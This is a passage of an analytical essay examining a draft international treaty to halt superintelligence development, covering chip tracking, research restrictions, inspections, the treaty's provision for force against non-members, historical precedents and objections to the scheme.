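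New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Old chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 chips would therefore depend heavily on honest reporting, sales records and informers.

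The agreement would also restrict research. Members would have to ban or monitor work on better training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. They could not help anyone teach or publish prohibited work. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of.

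A member that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. Scher and colleagues expect each country to rely largely on its own spies, and they propose offering whistleblowers asylum.

Scher and colleagues drafted their proposal on the assumption that existing models were not dangerous to use. In August 2025, it was not obvious to them that AI could do research well enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Sanders and Casar cited AI that could automate research as a reason for their ban. If Sanders and Casar are right, governments would now have to monitor what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid because it is more invasive.

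### One training run under the treaty

Suppose a company in a member country wants to train a new general-purpose language model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. It could not realistically do this in private, because training on 16 H100 chips would take about seven months. With 1,000 chips in a declared data centre, it could finish in three and a half days.

1. The company's government reports the plan to the technical body, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation.
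2. An American and a Chinese inspector visit the data centre and check that the company will use only methods on an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training starts.
3. The technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the training if it sees worrying abilities.
4. Officials can test the finished model and use the results to propose tighter limits.

The company would break the rules if it used the same amount of computation to improve a model built before the agreement, because the limit for such changes is 10^23. A new model ten times as large would also be illegal without a special exception.

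If the company were in a country that had not joined, members would normally refuse to sell it chips. If it trained the model anyway, it would be presumed under the agreement to be trying to build superintelligence, because it had exceeded the approval threshold without approval. Read literally, the agreement could therefore give a member grounds to act against that country over a run far smaller than many that companies had already completed by 2025.

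### Force against countries outside the treaty

Article XII of the agreement allows "Protective Actions" against anyone who seems to be developing superintelligence, whether or not their country is a member. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". A single member could act on credible evidence without consulting the others. Except in an emergency, it should first try sanctions and appealing to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate. The member must also publish its reasons, stop once the threat is over, and not occupy territory permanently.

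Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how early a state may strike when it expects an attack, and training a model is very different from the usual cases. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise.

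A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still be open to attack after leaving. The Executive Council would review each strike after it happened. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block any criticism of its own actions.

Applying the five questions to each clause separately gives the following result.

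| Text | Clause | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Cap on computing power outside the consortium | Prohibition |
| | Proof of safety before critical experiments | Routine reform |
| | Kill switch | Contingent emergency power, if a statute defined and limited it |
| British bill | Ban on superintelligence and automated AI research | Prohibition |
| | Records, precautions, inspections and suspension notices | Routine reform |
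| | Emergency directions | Contingent emergency power |
| American bill | Ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI | Prohibition |
| | Approval by the new department | Routine reform |
| Draft treaty | Ban on training above the ceilings and on some research | Prohibition |
| | Approval of smaller runs, monitoring of chips, inspections | Routine reform |
| | Urgent changes to the limits, which lapse after 30 days unless the council approves | Contingent emergency power |
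| | Force against countries that have not joined or have left | Exceptional measure |

The table leaves out force against current members, because they would have consented to it by joining. That consent might not mean much in practice, since a government that denied breaking the rules would hardly accept the bombing of its data centre just because an earlier government had signed the agreement.

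Article XII closely fits the Copenhagen School's account of securitization. Scher and colleagues warn of "the deaths of all people" and ask governments to accept force that would otherwise be very hard to justify. They don't yet have an audience that accepts this case, since they acknowledge that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist. For now, they suggest much milder, routine reforms: tracking chips, setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and paying for research on verification.

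### Earlier bans

The Biological Weapons Convention bans or permits work on dangerous organisms depending on its purpose. An AI agreement could not rely on purpose, because a developer with good intentions might create superintelligence by accident. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting computation regardless of its purpose. They also think that, although the world survived the Soviet Union's breach of the convention, it would not survive a single superintelligence.

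Human reproductive cloning is a more encouraging case. Britain made it a crime in 2001, while the United States has no federal law against it and the UN's 2005 declaration is not binding. Yet nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. A patchwork of laws was enough because cloning, unlike advanced AI, appealed to few people, offered little money or military advantage, and would not have endangered anyone else if one child had been cloned.

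The closest model for the treaty is the system of nuclear safeguards. Countries without nuclear weapons may use nuclear materials for peaceful purposes if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals. Like uranium, chips are expensive physical objects that come from a few suppliers. But a trained model is harder to secure than uranium, because a thief can copy it in hours and run it elsewhere. Better algorithms also let people do more with the same chips, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little.

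Nuclear controls have also been only partly successful. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains nothing like Article XII, so as precedents they cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes of 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that such attacks are lawful. The evidence for an attack can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found.

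### Why its authors think less would fail

Scher and colleagues reject a ban in only one country because others would keep developing AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. A lasting halt would therefore have to cover every country.

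Scher and colleagues would restrict research because training a model to a given level of ability takes less computation every year, by one estimate a third as much as the year before. At present, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After four more years at this rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. Governments would then have to monitor much smaller clusters, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Restricting the work of a few thousand researchers is partly meant to avoid that surveillance.

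Scher and colleagues argue that a short pause might not be enough, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. They doubt that AI can do this research itself, as some companies hope it will, because a system weak enough to be safe may not solve the problem, and one strong enough to solve it may already be out of control. They are also sceptical of relying on defences, because some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to use than to stop.

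Each step is reasonable if superintelligence is close and control is very hard. Someone who accepted only that superintelligence is close might prefer a shorter pause with a review at the end. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially.

### Objections and replies

The agreement would give the United States and China great power over everyone else. They could amend it without the other members' votes, and a country that disliked the change could leave only by giving up most of its AI hardware. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controls the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could dominate the world. But this assumes that somebody can control it, which they think is unlikely. Their reply may persuade people who expect AI to stay obedient, but it does little to address the concerns of a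 small country that would rather not depend on the United States and China.

Surveillance under a ban would be less of a problem than the wearable cameras Bostrom imagined, because inspectors would mostly watch data centres and few private individuals own 16 H100 chips. However, AI researchers would have much less privacy, and officials could misuse records of what researchers work on and where. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards, but leave the domestic laws to each government.

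The draft agreement is intended to limit research only on AI. This seems optimistic, because it also restricts improvements in making AI chips, and the paper notes that some of the same processes produce chips for smartphones. The paper cites as a precedent the United States government's control of encryption as a munition until 1996. But by then people abroad were already using strong encryption, so the example also shows how hard it is to contain knowledge that many people have.

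The risk of war is the most serious objection to Article XII. A government might mistake a large scientific computer for a secret AI project, or use the agreement as a pretext for an attack. If the target had nuclear weapons, a strike on one building could start a far larger conflict. Scher and colleagues answer that states will attack what they see as a mortal threat whatever a treaty says, so it is better to publish the conditions for an attack and deter people from creating such a threat. Clear conditions might prevent some misunderstandings, but they might also make an attack easier to order, because the attacker could claim legal authority and the other members would have promised not to object.

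Many people doubt that the threat is large enough to justify such measures. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much smaller dangers. This is a good argument for drastic action, but it leaves out the dangers of the treaty itself. If the agreement halved a 10 per cent risk of extinction but added a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, its value would depend on how much worse extinction would be than the war.

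A halt could also make the doubt harder to resolve. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions after researchers had solved control problems successfully for years and agreed that their methods worked. But researchers limited to small models might never be able to show that a method works on large ones. The agreement allows exceptions for safety tests, and Scher and colleagues envisage a jointly monitored project to develop more advanced AI at the end. Washington and Beijing would both have to approve the exceptions, and each would have to trust that the other was not using the tests to get ahead.
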